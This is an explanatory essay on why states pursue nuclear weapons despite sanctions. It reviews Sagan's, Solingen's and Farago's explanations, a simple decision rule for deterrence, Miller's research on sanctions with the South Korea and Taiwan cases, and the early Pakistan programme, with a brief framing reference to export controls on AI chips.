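# Why states keep building banned weapons under sanctions, and whether export controls on AI chips can deter state AI programmes

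## Why states seek banned weapons, and what it means to deter them

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The main legal barrier to it is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members that had not already tested a weapon promise never to acquire one, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear materials. Governments that want to enforce the ban, or to press states that never signed to accept it, rely largely on two economic tools. Sanctions are economic or political penalties meant to change a government's behaviour or deter it from acting. Export controls forbid the sale of particular goods, software or know-how to particular buyers, or require a licence for it.

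Since October 2022 the United States has also used export controls against a capability that no treaty bans. It restricts the sale to China of the specialised chips that supply most of the processing power, or compute, for training and running advanced artificial intelligence. Can such controls change a government's decision to pursue a capability, or only slow its progress? Nuclear policymakers have faced that question for decades, and most of the evidence comes from nuclear cases.

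It is hard to explain why a few states persisted with nuclear programmes despite severe hardship in a way that also accounts for the many that never tried to build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen more have some nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. In his account, most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of building one and decided against it. But North Korea built an arsenal under sanctions and after a famine, and Iran kept a nuclear programme going through decades of sanctions.

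### Fear, votes and prestige

The usual explanation is that states build nuclear weapons because they fear their rivals. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the security model in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). No world government protects states, so a state must respond when a rival gets the bomb. A strong state builds its own, while a weak one relies on a nuclear ally but can never be quite sure that the ally would risk its own cities. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, put it as "proliferation begets proliferation". On this account, the Soviet Union responded to the United States, Britain and France to the Soviet Union, China to American threats in the 1950s, India to China, and Pakistan to India. The model also fits cases of restraint. South Africa built six weapons while Cuban troops were in Angola and destroyed them when the Cold War ended. If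 fear is the only cause, outsiders can slow the spread of the bomb but cannot end it, because each new arsenal frightens another neighbour.

Sagan thinks it is too simple to explain weapons programmes as responses to security threats. Much of the evidence comes from leaders' own accounts of their motives, and leaders have good reason to claim that they acted for the nation. The rest is that the decision to build followed a threat, but a scholar who already knows about the decision can search the preceding years until they find a threat that fits.

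India is Sagan's main counterexample to the view that states build nuclear weapons out of fear. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. A frightened government would have started a crash programme or made every effort to get a nuclear guarantee from a superpower. Sagan instead finds a decade of infighting, with no crash programme and no consistent search for a guarantee. One head of India's Atomic Energy Commission lobbied loudly for a bomb, and his successor ordered a halt to preparations for a test. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974, she consulted a small circle of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister heard about the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government was struggling with a recession and a rail strike at the time, and public support for her rose by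 a third in the month after the test.

Sagan calls this the domestic politics model. The bomb serves scientists who want money and prestige for their laboratories, officers who want the weapon, and politicians who want votes. They can use a foreign threat to argue for it. Sagan admits that there is no firm evidence of Gandhi's motive, but the circumstantial evidence is hard to reconcile with defence as the main aim. Parts of the South African record also fit poorly with a defence motive. Research there began in 1971, on the authority of the minister of mines and four years before the Cubans arrived in Angola, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to carry. President de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. Officials later burned the programme's records, which suggests to Sagan that they feared what the African National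 Congress might do with a bomb.

His norms model treats weapons as symbols. Poor countries run loss-making national airlines because a modern state is supposed to have one, and in the 1950s a great power was supposed to have the bomb. France took its first two decisions towards a weapon in December 1954 and May 1955, before the humiliation at Suez in 1956 that is usually given as the cause. Several other European states capable of building a bomb, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, faced a Soviet threat at least as serious but did not build one. On this reading, France differed from them because it had lost an empire and wanted to remain a great power.

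By the 1990s, having nuclear weapons no longer signalled the same standing. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, and public support for keeping them rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Parliament still voted to join the NPT in November 1994, and the last weapons left by June 1996. The most recent would-be nuclear states were Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons would do more for the country's standing than being grouped with them. The United States and its allies also convinced Kyiv that defying the treaty would do it serious economic harm. Sagan thinks the treaty made this threat believable, because without it some of those countries would probably have stopped applying pressure.

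Sagan concludes that each model explains some cases well and others badly, which complicates policy because the models call for different remedies. An American promise to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally reassures the ally, but it also makes nuclear threats look like normal behaviour for a great power. The effect of sanctions also depends on why a government wants the bomb. Sanctions may work on a government that wants prestige, if the bomb would make it an outcast. A government that expects to be invaded will tolerate a great deal of economic hardship, and one that wants votes may even gain them from a dispute with another country.

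### Rulers who need trade and rulers who do not

Sagan conceded that nobody had a developed theory of when the domestic supporters of a bomb win. *Author's Response*, Etel Solingen's reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, restates her proposed theory, which is based on how rulers stay in power. Some rulers depend on economic growth through exports and foreign investment. A nuclear programme threatens their hold on office because it endangers the access to markets, capital and technology that this growth requires. Others depend on self-sufficiency, state and military enterprises, and nationalism. They have less foreign business to lose, and the bomb helps them appeal to nationalists. Solingen uses this to explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ended up without nuclear weapons while several Middle Eastern governments pursued them in the same decades.

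Her strongest evidence against the security model is the insecure states that never got the bomb, including Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan. Superpower protection does not explain the cases well either. North Korea had nuclear ambitions early on, when both China and the Soviet Union backed it, while Egypt, Brazil and Argentina reversed course without a superpower guarantee. Even where an ally's pressure clearly mattered, she asks why it worked. Taiwan gave in to American demands surprisingly easily, and she argues that this was because its ruling party could not risk the island's trade.

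If Solingen is right, sanctions are least threatening to the inward-looking rulers governments usually aim them at, and most threatening to the rulers who were least likely to want a bomb. Sanctions may also become less effective with use, since a country that has already lost its foreign trade has little left to lose. It is less clear how far her own cases prove the theory, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had both trading economies and American protection. She accepts that in Japan several causes pushed towards the same result, so it can't be credited to any one of them. She doesn't claim that her theory is the only explanation, and allows that the balance of power matters more in some cases.

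### Security of the country, survival of the regime

Niv Farago's *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) defends the older view. Farago grants that bureaucrats, voters and norms affect nuclear decisions, but argues that fear for security determines whether they push a state towards nuclear weapons or away from them. On India, he follows the political scientist Sumit Ganguly, who found that the government asked the superpowers for guarantees after 1964, that China threatened to open a second front during India's 1965 war with Pakistan, and that Indira Gandhi's continuing failure to get a satisfactory guarantee helped convince her to seek a nuclear capability. Farago and Sagan disagree partly about this diplomacy. Sagan stresses that Indian officials rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, while Farago stresses that they still wanted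 protection and could not get it. On Ukraine, Farago points out that Kyiv insisted on a written security assurance, a promise that a state which gives up a capability will be protected, or will not be attacked or overthrown.

Iran in the 1980s is his strongest example. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power in 1979, regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam. He froze the Shah's reactor contracts and cut the atomic energy organisation so deeply that many of its scientists emigrated. Iraq invaded in 1980 and was using chemical weapons by 1984, and foreign powers kept arming it. In 1984 Iran went back to its nuclear programme. Four years later the speaker of parliament, Rafsanjani, told the Revolutionary Guard that moral teachings count for little once a war becomes serious. This is an unusually clear case of a norm giving way to fear, because Khomeini, who had upheld the norm, was supreme leader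 throughout.

North Korea's decision in 1994 fits the security explanation less well. Kim Jong-il agreed to freeze his nuclear programme, against his generals' wishes, in return for security guarantees, economic help and better relations with the United States. Farago counts this as a security decision, but the danger he describes was economic collapse after the loss of Soviet support, and Kim wanted to secure his family's rule. Farago also treats de Klerk's wish to keep the bomb away from his political opponents as a security motive. If "security" includes all these motives, it includes most of what Sagan and Solingen mean by domestic politics. Solingen had already complained that such theories rely on elastic definitions.

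A country's security is different from regime survival, the rulers' interest in staying in power. A foreign invasion threatens both, but an embargo may impoverish the population while tightening the rulers' control over whatever is still for sale. Opening the economy can make the country richer but weaken the rulers' hold by creating people who no longer depend on the state. A bomb might expose a country to attack and still protect its ruler from overthrow or make him more popular. Rulers can also have reason to give up the bomb to stay in power. Kim offered to trade his programme away when the economy looked like the greater danger. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a decision is meant to protect the country or its rulers because, as Solingen notes, leaders prefer to present both building and giving up weapons as a matter of state interest.

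### What sanctions and controls can achieve

Claims that sanctions or export controls "worked" run together at least four different outcomes:

- A programme never starts. Most of the roughly thirty countries that, on an estimate Sagan cites, could have built a bomb in a hurry in the 1990s belong here.
- A programme stops. South Africa halted its work in 1989, and Argentina and Brazil announced the end of theirs in 1990.
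- A programme slows down. Farago's verdict on Iran after its war with Iraq is that outside pressure delayed the work without persuading the government to keep its commitments.
- A programme costs more. After India's 1974 test, supplier countries agreed lists of sensitive equipment and tightened their export rules, so any later buyer faced more expense and more risk.

A government has changed its decision only if it stops its weapons programme or never starts one. Making a programme slower or more expensive may still be well worthwhile for outsiders, because delay leaves time for diplomacy or a change of ruler, but the government is still pursuing the weapon.

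Programmes that never start are also the hardest to see. If a quiet threat of sanctions persuades a government to drop a planned weapons programme, nobody imposes sanctions and no case enters the record. The record therefore contains only cases in which the threat had already failed, and this selection effect makes sanctions look weaker than they are. Robichaud writes that sanctions have had mixed results in hard cases but that the prospect of them has deterred other states, a claim that the political scientist Nicholas Miller has tested statistically.

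Deterrence is also confused with denial. Denial keeps a state from getting the means to build something, whether or not it still wants to build it. Seizing a crate of centrifuge parts at customs is denial, even if the buyer orders more the next morning. Deterrence persuades a state not to try. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) analysed how discouraging an attack relates to defending against one, and strategists now distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Under deterrence by punishment, a state holds back because it expects to be hurt if it tries. Under deterrence by denial, it holds back because it expects the attempt to fail. Patrick Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares deterrence by denial to securing a parked car with an anti-theft device, which a thief sees and then looks for an easier target.

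Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial are ideas from war planning. An article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes the scholar John Mearsheimer, who says that punishment often means threatening an enemy's cities and industry, and that denial means convincing the enemy that he will fail on the battlefield. A weapons programme would fail in a laboratory or a factory instead. Threatening sanctions is deterrence by punishment. Export controls deny a government goods, but they become deterrence by denial only if the government gives up because its chances of success have fallen.

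Evidence of deterrence has to link a measure to an opponent's decision. A book review from Air University Press criticised a study of Israel's missile and civil defences for describing the improvements without connecting them to any enemy's decision to call off an attack. The same standard ought to apply to export controls. A count of blocked shipments measures denial, but showing deterrence would require evidence linking the controls to a decision by the other government, such as cancelling a project.

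### A rule for the decision

A simple rule brings the motives and the measures together. A state proceeds with a programme if

*pV* > *C* + *sL*

where *p* is the chance that the programme succeeds, *V* the value of success, *C* the cost of the programme, *s* the chance of sanctions and *L* the loss they would cause. The values are those of the people who decide, so *L* is what the rulers stand to lose, which may be much less than what the country loses. The encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a similar inequality for military attacks, weighing the likely cost of retaliation against the likely gain from attacking. The rule here adds *C*, because a weapons programme is expensive even if nobody objects to it.

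Deterrence by denial lowers *p*, and deterrence by punishment raises *sL*. Keisuke Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) makes a similar distinction in a formal model of war, where denial changes an aggressor's prospects of success and punishment increases the harm it would suffer. In the illustrative figures below, *C* stays at 10 and *sL* at 20 (a 50 per cent chance of sanctions that would cause a loss of 40, say), so the right-hand side is always 30.

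| Situation | *p* | *V* | *pV* | *C* + *sL* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export controls | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 30 | Proceeds |
| Controls reduce the chance of success | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Holds back |
| Same controls, but success is worth twice as much | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 30 | Proceeds |
| No controls, but an assurance halves the value of success | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 30 | Holds back |

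When a state values success at 100 (*V* = 100), controls deter it once they push its chance of success, *p*, below 0.3. When *V* is 200, they have to push *p* below 0.15. The sanctions needed rise even faster, since with *p* at 0.5 the expected loss must exceed 40 when *V* is 100 and 90 when *V* is 200. Governments that put up with decades of penalties may therefore value the weapon very highly, and need not be irrational or indifferent to pain.

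The rule also suggests why it is easier to prevent a programme than to stop one. Money already spent no longer affects the decision, and each technical success improves the odds. If the state in the first row has built most of its plant, the remaining cost might be 2 and the chance of success 0.8. *pV* would then be 80, and the expected loss from sanctions would have to exceed 78 to stop the programme, almost double the figure that would have prevented a start. Export controls that only make equipment more expensive can also leave the decision unchanged. If they raise *C* from 10 to 25 at the outset, the right-hand side is 45, still below the *pV* of 50, so the state goes ahead.

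Governments do not have these numbers, and their officials argue over the estimates. In the Indian debate of the 1960s, the prime minister opposed a bomb partly because of estimates that it would cost $42–84 million. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission promised fifty bombs for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Whoever estimates *C* or *p* has much influence over the decision, and often wants the programme. The rule also leaves out time. A five-year delay changes the answer only if the rulers are impatient or fear losing power before the work is finished.

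Export controls and sanctions reduce *V* less than any other term in the rule, and every motive that Sagan, Solingen and Farago describe contributes to it. Outsiders can still lower it. Robichaud argues that alliances reduce the benefits of a bomb by giving states another source of security, while inspections and the threat of sanctions raise the costs. A credible promise not to attack or overthrow a government should also lower *V* if that government feared attack, but would do little if it wanted prestige. Promises also matter on the cost side of the rule, because a threat of sanctions works only if the target believes it will be spared once it complies, a difficulty known as the assurance dilemma.

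Controls can also raise *V*. A government that sees them as the act of an enemy, or as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers, may want its own capability more than before. In the example, controls that reduce *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 defeat their own purpose if they also raise *V* above 150. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it is easy to mistake the effect of other causes for the effect of controls. The United States began campaigning to block arms sales to Iran in 1984, the year Iran returned to its nuclear programme. The war with Iraq could explain that decision without the embargo. Still, a government that was running out of weapons while its enemy bought freely abroad had one more reason to want a weapon it could make at home.

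## South Korea and Taiwan: programmes stopped by an ally's threats

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons because they doubted that the United States would go on protecting them. The United States pressed them to stop by threatening to withdraw that protection, along with loans and reactor fuel. South Korea agreed to stop in 1976. Taiwan agreed in 1977, resumed work in the 1980s and ended its programme permanently in 1988. These are among the few cases in which outside pressure ended a programme that was already under way.

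### Two allies that feared abandonment

In July 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more of their own fighting. By 1971 he had withdrawn one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops. Only three years earlier, North Korean commandos sent to kill President Park Chung-hee had come within sight of the presidential residence in Seoul. Park set up a secret weapons committee, and his government began looking for a way to make plutonium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. South Korea negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. In June 1975, weeks after the fall of South Vietnam, Park said publicly that his country would develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

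Taiwan's programme began earlier. After China tested a bomb in 1964, the defence ministry drew up a plan for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The physicist Wu Ta-you advised President Chiang Kai-shek against it, and the government settled for a slower effort under a nominally civilian research institute. Canada supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1973 and was of the same type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. By then Taiwan also had reason to fear losing American protection. It had lost its United Nations seat to Beijing in 1971, and Nixon had visited China the following year.

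### Loans, fuel and the alliance

India's test made American officials look much harder at what other countries were buying. South Korea was easy to pressure because its first nuclear power station, then under construction, was an American design that would run on American enriched uranium. The South Korean government also wanted a loan from the US Export-Import Bank for a second reactor, and Washington held it up. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned South Korean officials that the French plant would put at risk their access to American technology and finance, as well as the wider political and security partnership. South Korea, which had ratified the NPT in April 1975, dropped the French plant in January 1976.

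Park remained interested for some time. President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, which revived the original fear of abandonment. Carter suspended the plan in 1979. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead that October. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who then took power, needed American recognition and closed down what was left of the programme.

American officials blocked Taiwan's purchase of a West German reprocessing plant in 1973. In 1976 there were reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, and that September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that it would not do so. The next year the United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratories and shut down its research reactor while the two sides agreed new terms. American cooperation on Taiwan's power reactors, including their fuel, depended on compliance, and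 Taiwan met the demands.

Taiwan lost the alliance anyway. In December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing, and the defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. The nuclear programme had nothing to do with that decision, but Taiwan's leaders had given up a possible substitute for American protection shortly before losing the treaty. American arms sales continued. In the 1980s the institute's scientists resumed secret work, and by 1987 they were building a small installation for separating plutonium.

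The United States knew about it because the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, was a CIA informant. The agency brought him to America in January 1988, the month President Chiang Ching-kuo died. The Reagan administration demanded that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, close the research reactor and dismantle the installation. Lee agreed, and the programme ended.

### What dependence did

Washington could carry out most of these threats alone and with little harm to itself, because it controlled the loan, the fuel and the arms sales and had only to withhold them. Threatening the alliance was harder, because American troops in South Korea also protected American interests, and an abandoned ally would have had more reason than ever to build a bomb. But Park had already seen one American division leave, and Taiwan had seen Nixon go to Beijing. The history that made both governments want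 a bomb also made it easier for them to believe that the United States might abandon them.

American protection was valuable because a bomb could not have replaced it for many years. While either government built even a few crude weapons, it would have faced a stronger neighbour without American arms or aircraft. Solingen attributes Taiwan's decision to give up its programme to trade. Security and trade both favoured giving up the bomb, and the record is not enough to separate their effects. Still, both countries already depended on exports when they pursued the bomb, so an outward-looking economy did not stop them from trying, though it let Washington threaten their trade.

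Civilian nuclear power added to the pressure. Power reactors bring a country technically closer to a bomb, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) describes two political effects that work against proliferation. A country that buys reactors deals regularly with foreign firms, has visible sites for intelligence agencies to watch and usually has to accept inspections, so a parallel weapons effort is more likely to be detected. It also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, or to acquire them once they had a weapons programme.

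### Miller's study of the states that never started

Two cases can't show how often threats of this kind work. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the main attempt to answer that question, argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The selection effect hides this deterrence, because states that are deterred never start a programme and so are never sanctioned for one.

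The threat deters only if the target believes it and depends on the United States enough to be hurt. Miller dates the threat's credibility to the years after India's test, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties for states that took certain steps towards a bomb. One of them, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of assistance and trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that once there is reliable evidence of a violation, the president must make a formal determination and cannot simply decline to apply the law. This matters because a president will often have some other reason to spare a friendly government. A state's dependence on the United States includes trade, economic and military aid, and American troops on its territory.

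The study combines three kinds of evidence: a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The statistical test compares the periods before and after 1976, when the threat of sanctions became credible. If dependent states avoid the bomb simply because they are rich, democratic or well protected, dependence should have made them less likely to pursue it in the 1950s and 1960s too. If the threat of sanctions matters, the effect of dependence should appear or grow after 1976. Miller found that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in the later period. In his doctoral thesis (2014), he concluded that this deterrent effect accounts for most of the fall in the rate of new programmes.

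Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, published when he had just finished the thesis, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only a couple had done so since. It names Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended much on the United States.

Sanctions already in force have a much poorer record. Miller extended the research in his book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018; reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* by Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) and found that sanctions stopped a programme under way in three of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea since 2002.

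South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions because they started their programmes before the American laws existed and did not expect Washington to punish an ally. When it threatened to, they had to reconsider. A government that knows the penalty in advance and goes ahead has already decided that the bomb is worth it, so it learns nothing new when sanctions are imposed. Miller allows that sanctions can stop a programme in one other case, when they turn out harsher than the target expected, for instance because many other countries unexpectedly join the United States.

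South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. Congress didn't pass the first of the laws, the Symington Amendment, until that June, so the law can't have produced that decision. South Korea was responding to a delayed loan and a direct warning from the ambassador. Miller's theory allows for this, since a state can also learn that a threat is serious when the United States imposes a penalty.

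Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* also compares Iran before and after its 1979 revolution. Iran explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when it was an American client, and according to Miller a credible threat of sanctions helped persuade the Shah's government to scale back its plans. After the revolution Iran no longer depended on the United States, and the same threat did not deter it. Iran also changed in many other ways in those years and fought a war with Iraq, so dependence can't explain the whole difference. But comparing Iran with itself avoids one weakness of the global sample, which compares countries as different as Taiwan and Libya.

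### Ten tempted states

A policy of threatening sanctions can succeed and still look useless. Suppose that ten states are tempted to build a bomb and that a powerful trading partner threatens to sanction any that try. Seven depend on its market and arms, so they drop the idea. The other three have little to lose and go ahead. The partner sanctions all three, and none stops.

The threat of sanctions worked on seven states out of ten, but sanctions failed in all three cases where they were imposed. Studying only those three cases makes sanctions look ineffective. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, compares this to judging a speed limit by the number of speeding tickets, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

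The example can also include two dependent states that started their programmes before anyone made the threat. The partner sanctions them too, and both stop, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

| Group | States | Response | In the sanctions record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, warned in advance | 7 | Never start | Absent |
| Not dependent | 3 | Start and carry on | 3 failures |
| Dependent, started before the threat | 2 | Stop once sanctioned | 2 successes |

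The record now shows two successes in five cases, or 40 per cent, although the policy has worked on nine of twelve states. The record is likely to get worse with time. Once every government knows about the threat, no dependent state starts a programme by mistake, and the only new cases are states that sanctions were never going to stop. A falling success rate might therefore mean that the threat is working better than before. In the earlier decision rule, the remaining states are those for which *sL* is small or *V* is very large.

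The example assumes that the seven were tempted to build a bomb, which is hard to know in practice. If they had never wanted one, the sanctions record would look exactly the same, and the threat would have achieved nothing. The selection effect shows that a poor record is compatible with a successful policy, but not that the policy succeeded. Miller's comparison of dependent states before and after 1976 matters so much to his case because it is the only part of the statistical evidence that bears on the seven.

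### Few cases and several possible causes

That comparison rests on little data. It spans half a century and many countries, but states rarely start nuclear weapons programmes, and the trend is based on about a dozen starts before 1980 and a couple afterwards, so small changes in dating matter. For example, scholars often date the start of North Korea's weapons effort to about 1980, and counting it as a later start would raise the later total by half. That would not weaken Miller's theory, because North Korea did not depend on the United States. A single close American ally with a secret programme in the 1980s would weaken it considerably, and Taiwan comes close. Its revived programme doesn't count as a new start, but it was a dependent state's return to weapons work after the threat had become credible.

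The treaty is the most obvious rival explanation. The NPT came into force in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line, and Fuhrmann suggests that the post-1976 variable might partly reflect the treaty's effect. This is hard to test directly because the two periods overlap almost completely. When Miller included each country's ratification of the treaty in a version of his analysis, both ratification and dependence significantly reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb. He also points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force without a strong sanctions policy behind it. Most of the countries that worried Washington, including West Germany, Japan and Brazil, did not ratify it at first. This is decent evidence that the treaty was not enough by itself. It leaves open whether sanctions would have been enough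 without the treaty, which defines violations and makes it easier to get other governments to join in a penalty.

At about the same time, suppliers also tightened their export controls after India's test and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, argues that the group's effects are difficult to separate from those of American sanctions. Miller doubts that such controls do much unless penalties back them up, and he asks why they would have stopped only America's friends. The group included the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers, so its rules made equipment harder to get for everyone. Yet no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. This is a strong argument that controls did not cause the pattern, though they may have slowed the states that went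 ahead.

Alliances are harder to rule out as an explanation. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, but they also provide protection. A state that hosts them has more to lose from sanctions and less need of a bomb, and either could explain why it doesn't build one. Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms transfers and troop deployments alongside sanctions among the tools the United States has used to prevent proliferation, so American policymakers did not rely on one at a time. Miller's dividing line of 1976 helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of alliances, since most of the alliances were in place long before then. South Korea and Taiwan both had American defence treaties when they started their programmes, but they doubted that protection, and it was the threat to withdraw it that restrained them.

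The end of the Cold War came too late to start the decline, since new programmes were already rare in the 1980s. It may have helped keep the number low in the last decade of Miller's sample, but it might equally have raised it, because the Soviet Union's former clients lost their protector. The Soviet Union's earlier conduct is more of a problem for an account that gives the United States most of the credit, because American sanctions can hardly explain restraint in Eastern Europe. Andrew Coe, also in the roundtable, argues that the two superpowers in effect colluded. If Washington had let its friends build bombs, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same, and both would have lost influence, so each held back its own side.

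Jayita Sarkar, the historian among the reviewers, doubts that the threat was ever as firm as the laws suggest. After a new law in 1978, the Carter administration waived restrictions so that nuclear fuel could reach India, and Washington later waived sanctions on Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. She adds that the United States was in relative economic decline in the 1970s and needed its European allies and Japan too much to punish them. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but sees a clear change. Before 1980, European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Taiwan, Pakistan and Iraq. He finds no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards.

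Sarkar is right that exceptions weaken a threat, but a government with a great deal to lose may hold back even if it thinks it has a fair chance of a waiver. Most of the waivers went to states that Washington had a particular reason to favour at the time, so other states could not count on the same treatment.

Macdonald's other criticism, and the most damaging, is that Miller usually infers what governments believed from what they did. He treats a threat as credible if the state complied and as not credible if it didn't. But Taiwan may have believed American threats all along and carried on because it expected to lose American support whatever it did, or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Miller concedes that more evidence from inside the target governments would have improved the book, and blames the gap on a shortage of declassified documents and the limited number of languages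 he could work in.

The evidence falls furthest short of the study's boldest claim, that the threat of sanctions kept some states from ever starting a weapons programme. In South Korea and Taiwan, specific demands were followed by specific concessions, which comes close to showing that a threat changed a decision. For the states that never started, the evidence is mostly a statistical pattern. It is good evidence that fear of sanctions lowered the number of programmes, and the study makes it hard to argue that sanctions are useless because they so often fail once imposed. But nobody can yet say with confidence how many bombs the threat prevented, or name most of the governments it deterred.

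### Whether the threat still works

South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships in the 1970s. Both are now democracies, which may make them harder to threaten. *Liberal norms or coercive counterproliferation* (2025), an article about recent tension between Seoul and Washington, argues that liberal states regard threats and sanctions against one another as illegitimate. A government that coerces a liberal partner damages its claim to lead the group and may lead that partner and others to hedge against it. Macdonald also notes that if the United States reduces its commitments abroad, its allies have less to lose by defying it and more reason to want their own weapons.

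Miller also sees a danger in how the United States treats states that comply. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he discusses the assurance dilemma and adds credible assurances to the two conditions in his earlier work. He argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries that had limited their nuclear programmes, citing Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. He attributes the damage less to using sanctions too often than to failing to lift them, or to attacking a government after it has disarmed.

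He proposes involving Congress more closely in nuclear agreements, so that the next administration is less likely to abandon them, and making sanctions relief quick and substantial, with export credits if necessary. He also suggests giving nuclear restraint priority over other disputes, which could mean lifting sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme. A government that imposed those sanctions over terrorism or human rights would find this hard, because it would have to give up pressure on those issues to keep its word on the nuclear agreement.

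## Pakistan: a bomb built in spite of export controls

Pakistan, like South Korea and Taiwan, was an American partner that took aid from the United States but doubted its protection. It had far less industry than India, the rival it feared, and had to get much of what its nuclear programme needed from abroad. This should have made it vulnerable to both sanctions and export controls, but by the mid-1980s it had enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and in May 1998 it carried out its first nuclear tests.

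### The decision to build

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and with it the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. The American alliance had been little help. A 2005 study for the US Congress, *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (Cronin, Kronstadt and Squassoni), points out that Washington cut off military aid to both sides in the wars of 1965 and 1971, which hurt Pakistan far more than India.

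Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who became president after the defeat, secretly decided early in 1972 to seek nuclear weapons. As foreign minister in 1965, he had said that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. In terms of the earlier decision rule, he was claiming that *V*, the value of success, was so high that no likely cost would outweigh it. This was a politician's boast about hardship that other people would suffer, but it turned out to be a fair description of the policy, because the governments that followed his kept the programme going through two long periods of sanctions.

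In 1973 Bhutto opened talks with a French firm about a reprocessing plant, which would have given Pakistan plutonium. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the project more urgent and drew American attention to it. According to the National Security Archive (2010), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, US intelligence estimated in August 1974 that Pakistan could not have a weapon before 1980, and even then would need extensive foreign assistance.

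Bhutto might have accepted a deal. In April 1977 Warren Christopher, a senior State Department official, proposed offering him fighter aircraft, economic aid and reactor fuel if he gave up the French plant. President Carter was sceptical about much of the package, and the army overthrew Bhutto that July. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. Coe, one of his reviewers, argues that Pakistan had no reason to stop its programme in return for American favours because it expected to get them anyway.

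### Buying what was not on the list

India's test had used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful use, so the main exporting countries met in London to agree common rules. This group, known as the London Club, became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment and materials that they would export only under international inspection.

A reprocessing plant was plainly on the list. The United States stopped development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 because of the French contract, without announcing it. France cancelled the contract in 1978, partly under American pressure and partly because its officials had concluded that Pakistan wanted the plant only for weapons. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had taken power in the coup, told the American ambassador that relations were at their "lowest ebb". Pakistan looked for suppliers in Italy, Japan and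 Spain so that it could finish the plant without France, but the site remained an empty shell for decades.

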